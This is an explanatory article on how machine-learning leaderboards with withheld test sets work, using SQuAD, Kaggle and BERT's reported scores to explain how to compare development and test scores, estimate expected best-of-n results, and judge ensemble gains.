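# Machine-learning leaderboards as measurement: withheld test sets, unpublished entries, and ensembles versus single models

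## What is a leaderboard with a withheld test set, and how does an entry get its score?

A machine-learning leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their score on a shared test. Each row, or entry, usually gives the system's name, the team behind it, a date and one or more scores. Many leaderboards use a withheld test set, which means the organisers keep the answers, and sometimes the questions, private. A team therefore has to get its score from the organisers or from software they run.

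In 1987 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its first benchmark, or standardised test, for turning speech into text, and the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the boom in deep learning followed. Benchmarks of this kind began as an aid to funding decisions and are now, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models.

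### Training, development and test data

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", splitting the data. Developers fit a system to the training set, which they may use however they like. They compare versions of the system on the development set, a separate collection of labelled examples. The test set is for measuring the finished system.

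SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, shows why the separation matters. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the article. They then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. Because they divided the data by whole articles, no test paragraph appears in the training data. Their own simple system reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap, explained below) of 91.7% on the training questions and 51.0% on the development questions. It scored about 41 points lower on questions it had not seen because it had fitted the training questions too closely.

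A second version of the dataset, SQuAD 2.0, added over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, so a good system must also abstain on those questions. It has 130,319 training examples, 11,873 development examples and 8,862 test examples. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tested models that estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when the estimate passed a threshold. They followed the usual practice of choosing the threshold that scored best on the development set and keeping it for the test. Their best model scored 67.6 F1 on the development set and 66.3 on the test set. A small drop is expected because they fitted the threshold to the development questions, but the two sets also cover different articles, which may have contributed.

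Suppose a developer makes such choices by looking at the test score. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a team submits several copies of one model that differ only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets where training starts, and reports the highest score. The winning copy may be no better than the others, only luckier on these particular questions, and that luck will not carry over to new ones.

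Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, put the problem formally. Let $f$ be a trained system, $S$ a test set of $n$ examples from a population $D$, and $L$ a measure of error on one example. Averaged over the test set, the error is

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The quantity of interest is $L_D(f)$, the expected error on a fresh example. The test error $L_S(f)$ approximates it well as long as $f$ does not depend on $S$. If a developer chooses $f$ because $L_S(f)$ was low, that guarantee no longer holds, and the difference $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$ tends to be positive. A score that improves in this way is a case of adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues call the difference the adaptivity gap, and it was small in most of the contests they studied.

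Benchmark builders still use much the same split. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal question answering, has 500 test items that its makers never publish and 498 public validation items ("validation set" is another name for a development set). It also has 672 items in reserve to replace the test items if they leak.

### How a SQuAD model becomes a row in the table

Teams entering the SQuAD leaderboard start with the public training set, development set and official scoring script. Stanford asks them to work on the development set until they are satisfied with their model's performance, and then to submit the model itself.

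The team uploads its model to CodaLab, an online platform for running computational experiments, and runs it once on the public development set. CodaLab records the software environment, input files and command used for that run. The organisers can then repeat the run, replacing only the development file with the hidden test file, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explain in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. Access controls stop the team from reading the test file. The scoring script marks the model's answers, and the result appears on the leaderboard. If a model works on the public data but crashes on the hidden data, CodaLab's standard competition software does not show the team the error report, so the organisers have to pass it on by hand.

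The script computes two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022), a course handout, has a short example. The reference answer is "Albert Einstein" and the system answers "Einstein". EM is 0. For F1, precision $P$ is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, here 1 out of 1, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the system found, here 1 out of 2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

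$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

Test questions have several reference answers written by different people, and the script scores the system's answer against the one it matches best. A system that answers "Einstein" gets full marks on both measures if any of those people wrote just "Einstein". On a question without an answer, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. The final scores are averages over all questions.

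These rules set a floor of 48.9 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, the score of a program that always abstains, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer. The weakest baseline in the 2018 paper, BiDAF-No-Answer, is near the bottom of the public table with an EM of 59.174 and an F1 of 62.093. Crowdworkers, answering by majority vote, have 86.831 and 89.452. The top entry, from June 2021, has 90.939 and 93.214 and is labeled "ensemble", meaning that several trained models produced its answers together.

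### Who sees the questions and who sees the answers

SQuAD's procedure is one of three in common use. They differ in what crosses from one side to the other.

In the simplest arrangement, the organisers publish the test questions and the entrant sends back a file of predictions. The MS MARCO leaderboards, which rank search systems on real queries to Microsoft's Bing, work this way. Anyone can download the 6,837 evaluation queries for the passage-ranking task, but only the organisers know which passages count as relevant. The organisers never have to run anyone else's software, but they cannot directly check that a program rather than a person produced the file.

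The staff of Stanford's course on language processing wanted students to upload predictions but could not release the official SQuAD test questions, so they made a class test out of half the official development set. Because the answers to that set were already on the internet, they forbade students to use it and added some newly written questions with unpublished answers. A system that did well on the old questions and badly on the new ones would reveal that a student had broken the rule.

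Sending in code or a model, as SQuAD requires, prevents that, because the entrant sees neither the questions nor the answers. It also gives the organisers a working system that they can run later on new questions. However, it causes technical trouble because every team's software needs different libraries and commands. Google's *Submit to the EfficientQA leaderboard* therefore has teams submit a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Teams may make one official submission every three days, plus any number of trial runs on 100 development examples.

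Companies that sell access to a large model seldom release the model itself, so organisers who want to rank it must send their questions to the company's API, the interface through which outside programs use the model, and mark the replies. The answers stay private, but the company's servers receive the questions. ARC Prize, which runs a contest and a leaderboard built on abstract puzzles, requires the companies it tests to agree to retain no data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still describes the 120 tasks that have passed through commercial APIs as "semi-private", with some risk of leakage, and reports that a further 120 are kept fully private. Without a special agreement, companies keep the questions for longer. *First Proof* (2026) describes testing a set of unpublished research questions on company models with data sharing for training switched off, knowing that Google would still hold the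 data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

| What the organisers receive | Does the entrant get the questions? | Does the entrant get the answers? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of predictions | Yes | No | MS MARCO |
| Code or a model | No | No | SQuAD, EfficientQA |
| Replies from a company's API | Yes, on the company's servers | No | ARC Prize's semi-private tasks |

The design also determines which systems can take part. ARC Prize's main contest runs submitted code without internet access. According to its 2026 rules, this excludes systems that call GPT or Claude. Those models appear on a separate leaderboard, with scores from the semi-private tasks.

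### Kaggle's two-part test

As a further precaution, the contest platform Kaggle divides the test data into a public part and a private part. In the classic format, entrants download all the test examples without labels, shuffled together so that nobody can tell which part an example belongs to, and submit predictions for all of them. The server scores both parts on submission but shows only the public score during the contest. At the deadline it reveals the private scores, which decide the winners. *The Ladder* (2015) reanalyses a contest on photo quality in which 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples were public and 8,400 were private.

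The public part of the test set produces a public score, but its answers stay hidden. The private part protects against tuning to that score. If a team has made a hundred small changes and kept those that raised its public score, the private part gives a second measurement that played no role in those choices.

The order sometimes changes a great deal between the public and private scores. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, describe M5, a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, in which many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because it raised their public scores. The private part covered a period in which the usual June rise in sales did not happen. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far, and others climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. This was partly bad luck, since the two parts covered different weeks instead of being drawn at random. In another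 contest, on stock prices, the private scores came from trading that took place after submissions had closed, so no one could have leaked the answers.

Smaller reversals can happen in less dramatic circumstances. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one entrant's full record from a recent Kaggle contest. The entrant's best model on the private part scored 0.860 there and 0.844 on the public part, while a reference model scored 0.856 on the public part and 0.832 on the private part. The entrant attributes this to overfitting to the public part. But chance alone may explain it, because the public part had a few hundred rows, and an accuracy near 0.85 measured on 300 rows has a standard error of about two percentage points.

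### One deadline, or a table that never closes

Kaggle contests have an end date, as do evaluations at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run for three decades. All teams in a TREC evaluation have the same deadline. Each submits a small number of runs, typically three, and learns nothing about the others' results until its own are in. Anyone may use the test material afterwards, but researchers treat results obtained then as weaker evidence.

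The SQuAD and MS MARCO leaderboards accept entries for years. Lin and colleagues, who organise the MS MARCO leaderboards, describe TREC as a simultaneous game and a leaderboard as a sequential one, in which all players see each move immediately. The sequential format suits a field where a model may be obsolete in six months and nobody wants to wait for next year's conference. But later entrants can also learn something about the hidden test set from each published score. A team can take the leader's published code, change the random seed and take first place by luck.

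Organisers respond by limiting submissions. MS MARCO asks each team to submit no more than two runs in any 30 days, and not to submit runs that differ only in small settings. One server at the Technical University of Munich is stricter. It allows a single evaluation, of the final system, and blocks updates to a method's results for two weeks after a submission. Interest in the one-off format has also revived. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam for language models, with a published digital fingerprint of the encrypted questions so that outsiders can check that nobody altered them.

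### Three facts behind a row

To interpret a row, a reader needs to know what the team submitted, how it built the system, and how many attempts came before. The leaderboard's rules normally specify what teams submit, but how a team built its system may be harder to find out. For example, SQuAD's top row names a system, "IE-Net (ensemble)", and a team, but links to no paper.

The number of attempts is the fact that leaderboards most often omit. Neither SQuAD's table nor MS MARCO's has a column for it. Leaderboards also differ in which attempt they display. CodaLab's software shows a team's latest submission, whereas Kaggle's public table and Stanford's class leaderboard show the best one. Showing the best one favours teams that try more often. *LLM Olympiad* notes that a team can try many variants in private and submit only the winner, so even a full count of submissions would give only the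 minimum number of attempts.

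## What can be compared when a results table has missing development or test scores?

Researchers who publish a new system usually print its scores next to older ones copied from papers and leaderboards. These tables often have gaps, because one system has only a test score and another only a development score. Two scores are directly comparable if they come from the same questions. A development score and a test score come from different questions, so the difference between them depends on both the systems and which set is easier.

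A well-known example is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a Google language model of the same name. The model learned first from a large body of unlabelled text and then, in a step called fine-tuning, from labelled examples of each task. The paper reported record scores on eleven language tasks, including SQuAD.

### The SQuAD scores in the BERT paper

The October 2018 version of the paper gives these F1 scores for SQuAD 1.1, the version of the dataset in which every question has an answer.

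| System | Development F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| nlnet (ensemble) | – | 91.7 |
| QANet (ensemble) | – | 90.5 |
| nlnet (single) | – | 90.1 |
| QANet (single) | – | 89.3 |
| BiDAF+ELMo (single) | 85.8 | – |
| R.M. Reader (single) | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| R.M. Reader (ensemble) | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| BERT-base (single) | 88.5 | – |
| BERT-large (single) | 90.9 | – |
| BERT-large (ensemble) | 91.8 | – |
| BERT-large (single, with TriviaQA) | 91.1 | 91.8 |
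| BERT-large (ensemble, with TriviaQA) | 92.2 | 93.2 |

BERT-base has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and BERT-large has 340 million. For the last two rows, Devlin and colleagues added TriviaQA, a separate question-answering dataset, to the training data.

The dashes have different causes. Devlin and colleagues took the nlnet and QANet scores from the public leaderboard, which shows only test results. Development scores for these systems existed, since Stanford tells teams that they will receive official scores on both the development and test sets. The leading systems also had no up-to-date public descriptions that could supply the missing scores.

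BERT-base and the two BERT-large rows without TriviaQA have no test scores because Devlin and colleagues chose to send SQuAD's organisers only their best system. They call this their first and only test submission, although it accounts for two leaderboard rows, a single model and an ensemble, both dated 5 October 2018.

Sometimes a dash only means that a paper left out a number that others had. The original table also lists a human test score of 91.2, but no human development score. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) lists a human development score of 90.5.

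The BiDAF+ELMo score seems to be in the wrong column. Stanford's leaderboard has a test F1 of 85.833 for what appears to be the same system, and Rajpurkar and colleagues also list 85.8 as a test score.

### Checking the claimed gains

Devlin and colleagues state that BERT beat the top leaderboard system by 1.5 F1 as an ensemble and by 1.3 as a single model. Readers can confirm the ensemble figure by subtracting the top system's 91.7 from BERT's 93.2, because both are test scores for ensembles.

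The systems may still have had different training data. The leaderboard let teams train on any public data, which Devlin and colleagues give as their reason for adding TriviaQA. On the development set, adding it raised F1 by 0.4 for the ensemble and 0.2 for the single model. If the effect was similar on the test set, BERT's ensemble would have led by about 1.1 F1 without TriviaQA.

The size of BERT's gain also depends on which nlnet entry it is measured against. The leaderboard lists two nlnet ensembles from September 2018, one from the 9th that scored 91.202 and one from the 26th that scored 91.677. Devlin and colleagues used the later one. Yang and colleagues list the earlier one, and compared with that score, the same BERT result is a gain of 2.0.

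The claimed single-model gain of 1.3 is harder to explain. In the October table, the best earlier single model is nlnet with 90.1, which makes BERT's gain 1.7. The later version of the paper keeps the claim of 1.3 but drops the single-model leaderboard rows, so readers can't check the claim against its table. The leaderboard also shows a difference of 1.7, with 91.835 for BERT's single model and 90.133 for nlnet's. No other single model from before BERT gives a difference of 1.3. Among the leading systems, only QANet's ensemble does, with a score of 90.490, which is 1.345 below BERT's single model. Devlin and colleagues may have subtracted the wrong row, or an entry may have since disappeared from the leaderboard. The surviving scores suggest that the paper understates BERT's gain over other single models.

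The comparison is simpler in the SQuAD 2.0 table, which is in the later version of the paper. A single BERT-large model scored 83.1 on the test set, 5.1 points above the best earlier single model in the table, which scored 78.0. The leaderboard lists a score of 80.2 from two days before BERT's entry, but that system already used BERT, and the table excludes such systems.

### Ranking systems across columns

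BERT-base scored 88.5 on the development set, and nlnet's ensemble scored 91.7 on the test set. The 3.2-point difference does not measure how far apart the systems are, because BERT-base answered 10,570 questions about 48 Wikipedia articles and nlnet answered 9,533 questions about 46 others. nlnet also combined several models, which usually raises a score.

Systems with both scores give some idea of how much the change of questions matters.

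| Task | System | Development | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Human | 90.5 | 91.2 | +0.7 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | R.M. Reader (single) | 86.3 | 86.6 | +0.3 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | BERT-large (single, with TriviaQA) | 91.1 | 91.8 | +0.7 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | BERT-large (ensemble, with TriviaQA) | 92.2 | 93.2 | +1.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Yang and colleagues' model | 92.4 | 92.6 | +0.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Human | 89.0 | 89.5 | +0.5 |
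| SQuAD 2.0 | BiDAF-No-Answer | 62.6 | 62.1 | −0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | DocQA | 64.8 | 62.3 | −2.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | BERT-large (single) | 81.9 | 83.1 | +1.2 |
| CoNLL-2003 | ELMo-based system | 95.7 | 92.2 | −3.5 |
| CoNLL-2003 | BERT-large | 96.6 | 92.8 | −3.8 |

On SQuAD 1.1, humans and every system with both scores did slightly better on the test set than on the development set, so the test questions are probably a little easier. If BERT-base followed the same pattern, it would score between 88.7 and 89.5 on the test set. That would put it below both versions of nlnet, but it could be above or below QANet's single model, which scored 89.3. This estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that BERT-base behaves like the other systems.

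On SQuAD 2.0, that kind of estimate would have been too low for BERT. Three older systems scored between 0.5 and 2.5 points lower on the test set than on the development set. Applying the same correction to BERT's development score of 81.9 would have given a test score between 79.4 and 81.4, but BERT scored 83.1.

CoNLL-2003, which tests how well systems find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, has a much larger gap. Devlin and colleagues averaged their scores over five training runs, so one unlucky run cannot explain it. The dates of the articles are a more likely cause. According to *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, the English training and development articles date from the end of August 1996, and the test articles from December. The training articles therefore probably contain many of the names in the development set, but fewer of those in the test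 set.

Development and test scores can differ even when no learning has taken place. WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests with hidden test labels. Systems did so badly on WNLI that *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) followed Devlin and colleagues in answering every question with the most common label. This scored 56.3% on the development set and 65.1% on the test set. The 8.8-point increase comes entirely from the different proportions of labels in the two sets.

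A third system with both scores can sometimes link two systems that were scored on different sets. In Yang and colleagues' table, RoBERTa has only a development score and SpanBERT only a test score, both 94.6. XLNet scored 94.5 on the development set and 95.1 on the test set. RoBERTa is 0.1 above XLNet on the development set and SpanBERT is 0.5 below it on the test set, which suggests that RoBERTa is better than SpanBERT by about 0.6. But the change from development to test on SQuAD 1.1 ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 across systems, so this indirect comparison is too imprecise to establish a difference of 0.6.

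### What development scores are for

For each GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates for BERT, which control how much the model changes at each training step, and kept the one with the best development score. They then made one test submission for BERT-base and one for BERT-large.

Development scores also let researchers run ablations without using test submissions. An ablation removes part of a system to find out how much that part contributed. BERT-base has a development F1 of 88.5 on SQuAD 1.1. When Devlin and colleagues left out a training exercise in which the model judges whether one sentence follows another, the score was 87.9. When they also made the model read only from left to right, the score fell to 77.8, and adding another network on top raised it to 84.9. The altered versions have no test scores, but all four development scores come from the same questions,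 so they can be compared directly.

Yang and colleagues likewise reported development scores for all their versions and submitted only the best one for testing. Their method, which trains a model on slightly distorted inputs, raised the development F1 from 91.4 to 92.4. The 91.4 comes from their own retraining of BERT-large and is higher than the 90.9 that Devlin and colleagues had published. If they had compared their result with the published score, they would have credited their method with a gain of 1.5 instead of 1.0.

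Published development scores also help researchers who rebuild a system from its description and want to check that the copy works as well as the original. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, point out that the top GLUE systems could differ by a tenth of a percentage point on the test set, while one system's development and test scores could differ by a point or more. A copy's development score therefore can't be reliably compared with the original's test score, so researchers have to use up a test submission to check the copy unless the original's development score is also published.

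A large gap between a system's development and test scores can be a sign that something has gone wrong, and comparing it with other systems' gaps on the same two sets can help locate the cause. Phang and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, GPT and ELMo, on GLUE and published both sets of scores. On a task about whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT's F1 fell from 88.5 on the development set to 71.9 on the test set. The scores of GPT and ELMo fell by similar amounts, so the cause is probably in the data.

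On QNLI, a GLUE task built from SQuAD, BERT's accuracy rose from 90.5 on the development set to 91.1 on the test set, and GPT's rose from 82.6 to 87.2, but ELMo's fell from 74.0 to 62.6. Harder test questions probably don't explain the drop, since the other two models improved on the same test set. The cause may be an error in the submitted file or a difference in how ELMo's developers prepared the data. Without the development scores, ELMo would have just looked weak on this task.

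### More trials give a higher best score

A development score is harder to interpret if it is the best of many runs. Fine-tuning BERT-large sometimes failed on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues ran "several random restarts", each repeating the training with a different random seed, and kept the run with the best development score. They do not say how many restarts they ran. For the four GLUE tasks with little training data, Phang and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times and reported the best result.

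In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks and varied only two random seeds between runs, to measure how much difference the seeds can make. One seed set the starting values of the final layer, which contains 0.0006% of the model's parameters. The other set the order of the training examples.

| GLUE task | Runs | Earlier published development scores | Best development score |
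|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 625 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 |
| CoLA | 625 | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 |
| MRPC | 625 | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 |
| SST | 225 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 |

On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the best run was 6.9 points above the higher of the two earlier scores. The development set has only 277 examples, so the gap is about 19 examples. Single runs on RTE had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, partly because some of them failed to learn anything useful. The standard deviation was only 0.28 points on SST, which has 67,000 training examples compared with 2,500 for RTE. SQuAD 1.1 has about 88,000 training examples, so restarts probably matter much less there than on RTE.

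The number of training runs understates the number of chances to get a high score when each run is scored more than once. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues scored each model about 30 times during training and found that scoring more often raised the expected best result. The best score was still rising after hundreds of runs.

Part of this rise is real, because some runs fail to learn and it makes sense to discard them. But a run can also score highest on those 277 questions by luck, and a test score for the chosen run helps distinguish luck from a better model. On RTE, Phang and colleagues chose the best of 20 restarts and the best of five training recipes, and scored 83.4 on the development set and 80.1 on the test set. Selection may explain some of the 3.3-point drop, though the test questions may also have been harder.

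### Calculating the expected best score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* that researchers report how the best development score grows with the number of trials. Suppose each trial gives a score $V$, drawn independently from the same distribution. The best of $n$ trials is $V_n^*$. It is no higher than some value $v$ only if all $n$ scores are no higher than $v$, so

$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n.$$

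The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is the probability that it is at most $v$ minus the probability that it is below $v$. Multiplying each possible score by this probability and adding up gives the expected best score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right].$$

For example, suppose that a training run is equally likely to score 80, 81, 82, 83 or 84. The average is 82. With three runs, the chance that all of them score 83 or less is $(4/5)^3$, or 64/125, so the chance that at least one scores 84 is 61/125. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 37/125 for a best score of 83, 19/125 for 82, 7/125 for 81 and 1/125 for 80. The expected best score is then

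$$\frac{80 \times 1 + 81 \times 7 + 82 \times 19 + 83 \times 37 + 84 \times 61}{125} = 83.2.$$

The best of ten runs scores about 83.9, so a team that reports it will tend to be 1.9 points ahead of a team that trains the same system once.

The true distribution is unknown, so *Show Your Work* estimates it from the scores a team has already collected while tuning, which requires no further training. The result is a curve of the expected best score against the number of trials.

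These curves can change which system appears better. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a neural network to sort film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network had the higher one with more. A table that gives only the best scores, 39.8 for logistic regression and 40.5 for the neural network, doesn't show that the ranking depends on the number of trials.

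"Show Your Work" also used the method to estimate how much work had gone into published results. For BiDAF, an early SQuAD system, the expected best exact-match score reached the original paper's development score after 55 trials and 18 days of computing on a graphics processor. BiDAF's developers may have needed fewer trials, since they could have known from experience which settings to try. Their paper reported neither the number of trials nor how they chose the settings.

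### Objections to the expected-best curve

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average. The formula is exact if the five scores in the example are the only possible ones. If they are a sample from five actual runs, the estimate tends to be low because the formula draws from them with replacement and can pick the same run three times. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over all sets of three different runs. Of the ten such sets in the example, six have a best score of 84, three have 83 and one has 82, so the average is 83.5 instead of 83.2.

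The difference can reverse a comparison. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the averaged estimate ranked a simple neural network above a more complex one that was actually better. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to compute error bars for the estimate by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. When the estimate was for the best of 20 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

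Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) defended their estimate from *Show Your Work* in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They agreed that it was biased but found that the unbiased version varied more from sample to sample. In their simulations, the original estimate had a lower average squared error. When they compared two text classifiers with between 15 and 30 trials each, the unbiased version picked the wrong one more often. However, they compared the classifiers at the full number of trials, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. Their result is therefore also evidence against the common practice of comparing two systems by their best scores.

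The choice of formula may matter less than the number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same experiment. The samples suggested opposite conclusions about whether the more complex network would ever overtake the simpler one, while the two formulas gave similar answers within each sample. Lourie and colleagues therefore developed confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a chosen probability. With 48 trials each for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor, the 80% bands were far enough apart to favour the newer model at every number of trials.

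Whichever formula a researcher uses, the calculation assumes that trials are independent, which is true when a program picks settings at random but not when a person looks at each result before choosing the next settings. Comparing systems after equal numbers of trials may also be unfair, because people already know good settings for a popular system and can search a narrower range. *Show Your Work* acknowledges both problems and warns against extending the curve beyond the number of trials that a team has run.

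### Who publishes development scores?

When *Show Your Work* appeared, most papers lacked the information that this kind of analysis needs. *Show Your Work* examined 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported the best settings, but only 24% reported development accuracy and 10% reported the number of trials.

One recommendation is that leaderboards publish a development score next to each test score. UT Austin does this on its leaderboard for CREAK, a test in which systems judge whether short factual claims are true, though the page does not state whether entrants must supply the development score. The top system scores 88.2 on the development set and 88.6 on the test set, and each of the other three models has a gap of 0.6 points or less, so a five-point gap would stand out. The table also has a column for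 a "contrastive" set, on which the same four models score 14 to 19 points lower than on the test set. Similar development and test scores therefore do not guarantee that a system will do equally well on a different kind of question.

SQuAD could have published the same information at little cost, since its organisers already gave each team an official development score.

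## Why are ensembles and single models listed separately?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models. It usually scores higher than any one of them, and almost any team can get that increase by training more models. SQuAD ranks ensembles and single models in one table but labels nearly every row as one or the other. Research papers often compare single models only with other single models, and ensembles only with other ensembles. *ALBERT* (2019), which introduced a version of BERT with fewer parameters, reports its best results separately for single models and ensembles.

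### How an ensemble reaches one answer

Suppose three models estimate the probability that a paragraph answers a question as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If the ensemble averages these estimates, it gets 0.57 and tries to answer. If it takes a majority vote instead, it abstains by two votes to one, because voting ignores how confident each model is.

ALBERT's SQuAD ensemble averages its models' scores for each candidate stretch of text and for the decision that the question is unanswerable (*Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, 2022). *Gestalt* (2020) points out that averaging gives a poor model as much influence as a good one and lets a single extreme score change the result. *Gestalt* proposes stacking, in which another model learns from examples how to combine the members' outputs.

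*Ensemble ALBERT on SQuAD 2.0* (Li, Li and Peng, 2021) compares ways of combining the same four ALBERT models, which differed only in their random starting values. The best single model had a development F1 of 88.4. Averaging the models' raw scores gave 89.6, and voting, with each model's vote weighted by its own F1, gave 89.7. Adding the averaged result to the vote as a fifth member left the score at 89.7, probably because it contained no new information. Combining the models raised F1 by at least 1.2 points, while the choice of method changed it by about 0.1.

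### Why combining models helps

A majority vote of three models that are each right 80% of the time can be more accurate than any one of them. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With seven such models, the majority is right 96.7% of the time.

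Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which limits the gain. The effect is easiest to calculate for averages. Let each of $M$ predictors have an error with variance $s^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the sum contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)rs^2}{M^2} = rs^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{M}.$$

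Adding models shrinks only the second term. Seven predictors with independent errors reduce the variance to about 14% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 83%, and adding more predictors cannot bring it below 80%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to voting and concludes that adding voters does not by itself make a majority reliable.

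*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out the limit for votes directly. In its model, every voter has a hidden score on each question and gets the question wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The score combines a part that all the voters share, such as how hard the question is, with a part of the voter's own. If each voter has accuracy $\alpha$ and the hidden scores have correlation $\rho$, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

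$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 11.7%. An unlimited number of them would be right 88.3% of the time, which is slightly worse than three independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the ensemble is no better than any one member.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Combining the models at the top of a leaderboard may therefore improve accuracy less than their scores suggest.

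In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors. Differences in ability between the models probably contributed too, since weaker models can outvote the best one when all votes count equally.

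Choosing an ensemble's members for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared unusually diverse ensembles with others whose members were about equally capable. The diverse ones gave 0.9 more correct answers per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.2 more on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, they gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100. They also gave 4.3 fewer wrong ones, because their members more often failed to agree on any answer.

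### Ensemble gains on SQuAD 2.0

Many teams submitted the same system to SQuAD 2.0 both as a single model and as an ensemble, often within a few days. Comparing the two scores gives a rough measure of how much ensembling improves the score, although a team may have made other changes between submissions.

| System | Single model F1 | Ensemble F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 90.9 | 92.2 | 1.3 |
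| Retro-Reader on ALBERT | 91.4 | 92.6 | 1.2 |
| SemBERT | 87.9 | 88.9 | 1.0 |
| SG-Net | 87.9 | 88.8 | 0.9 |
| SAN | 71.4 | 73.7 | 2.3 |
| Lunet + Verifier + BERT | 86.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

The first four ensembles closed between 8% and 14% of the gap between the single model's score and a perfect score. By comparison, voting among three independent models, each 80% accurate, would remove 48% of their errors. SAN, which predates BERT, gained more than any of the four ensembles. Lunet gained less than 0.01 F1, although its exact-match score rose by 0.5.

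A one-point gain is small compared with the difference between BERT and its predecessors but large compared with the gaps at the top of the table. The leading entry is 0.03 F1 ahead of the second, which is 0.08 ahead of the third. Only 0.6 points separate first place from tenth. ALBERT ranks 26th as a single model and 14th as an ensemble.

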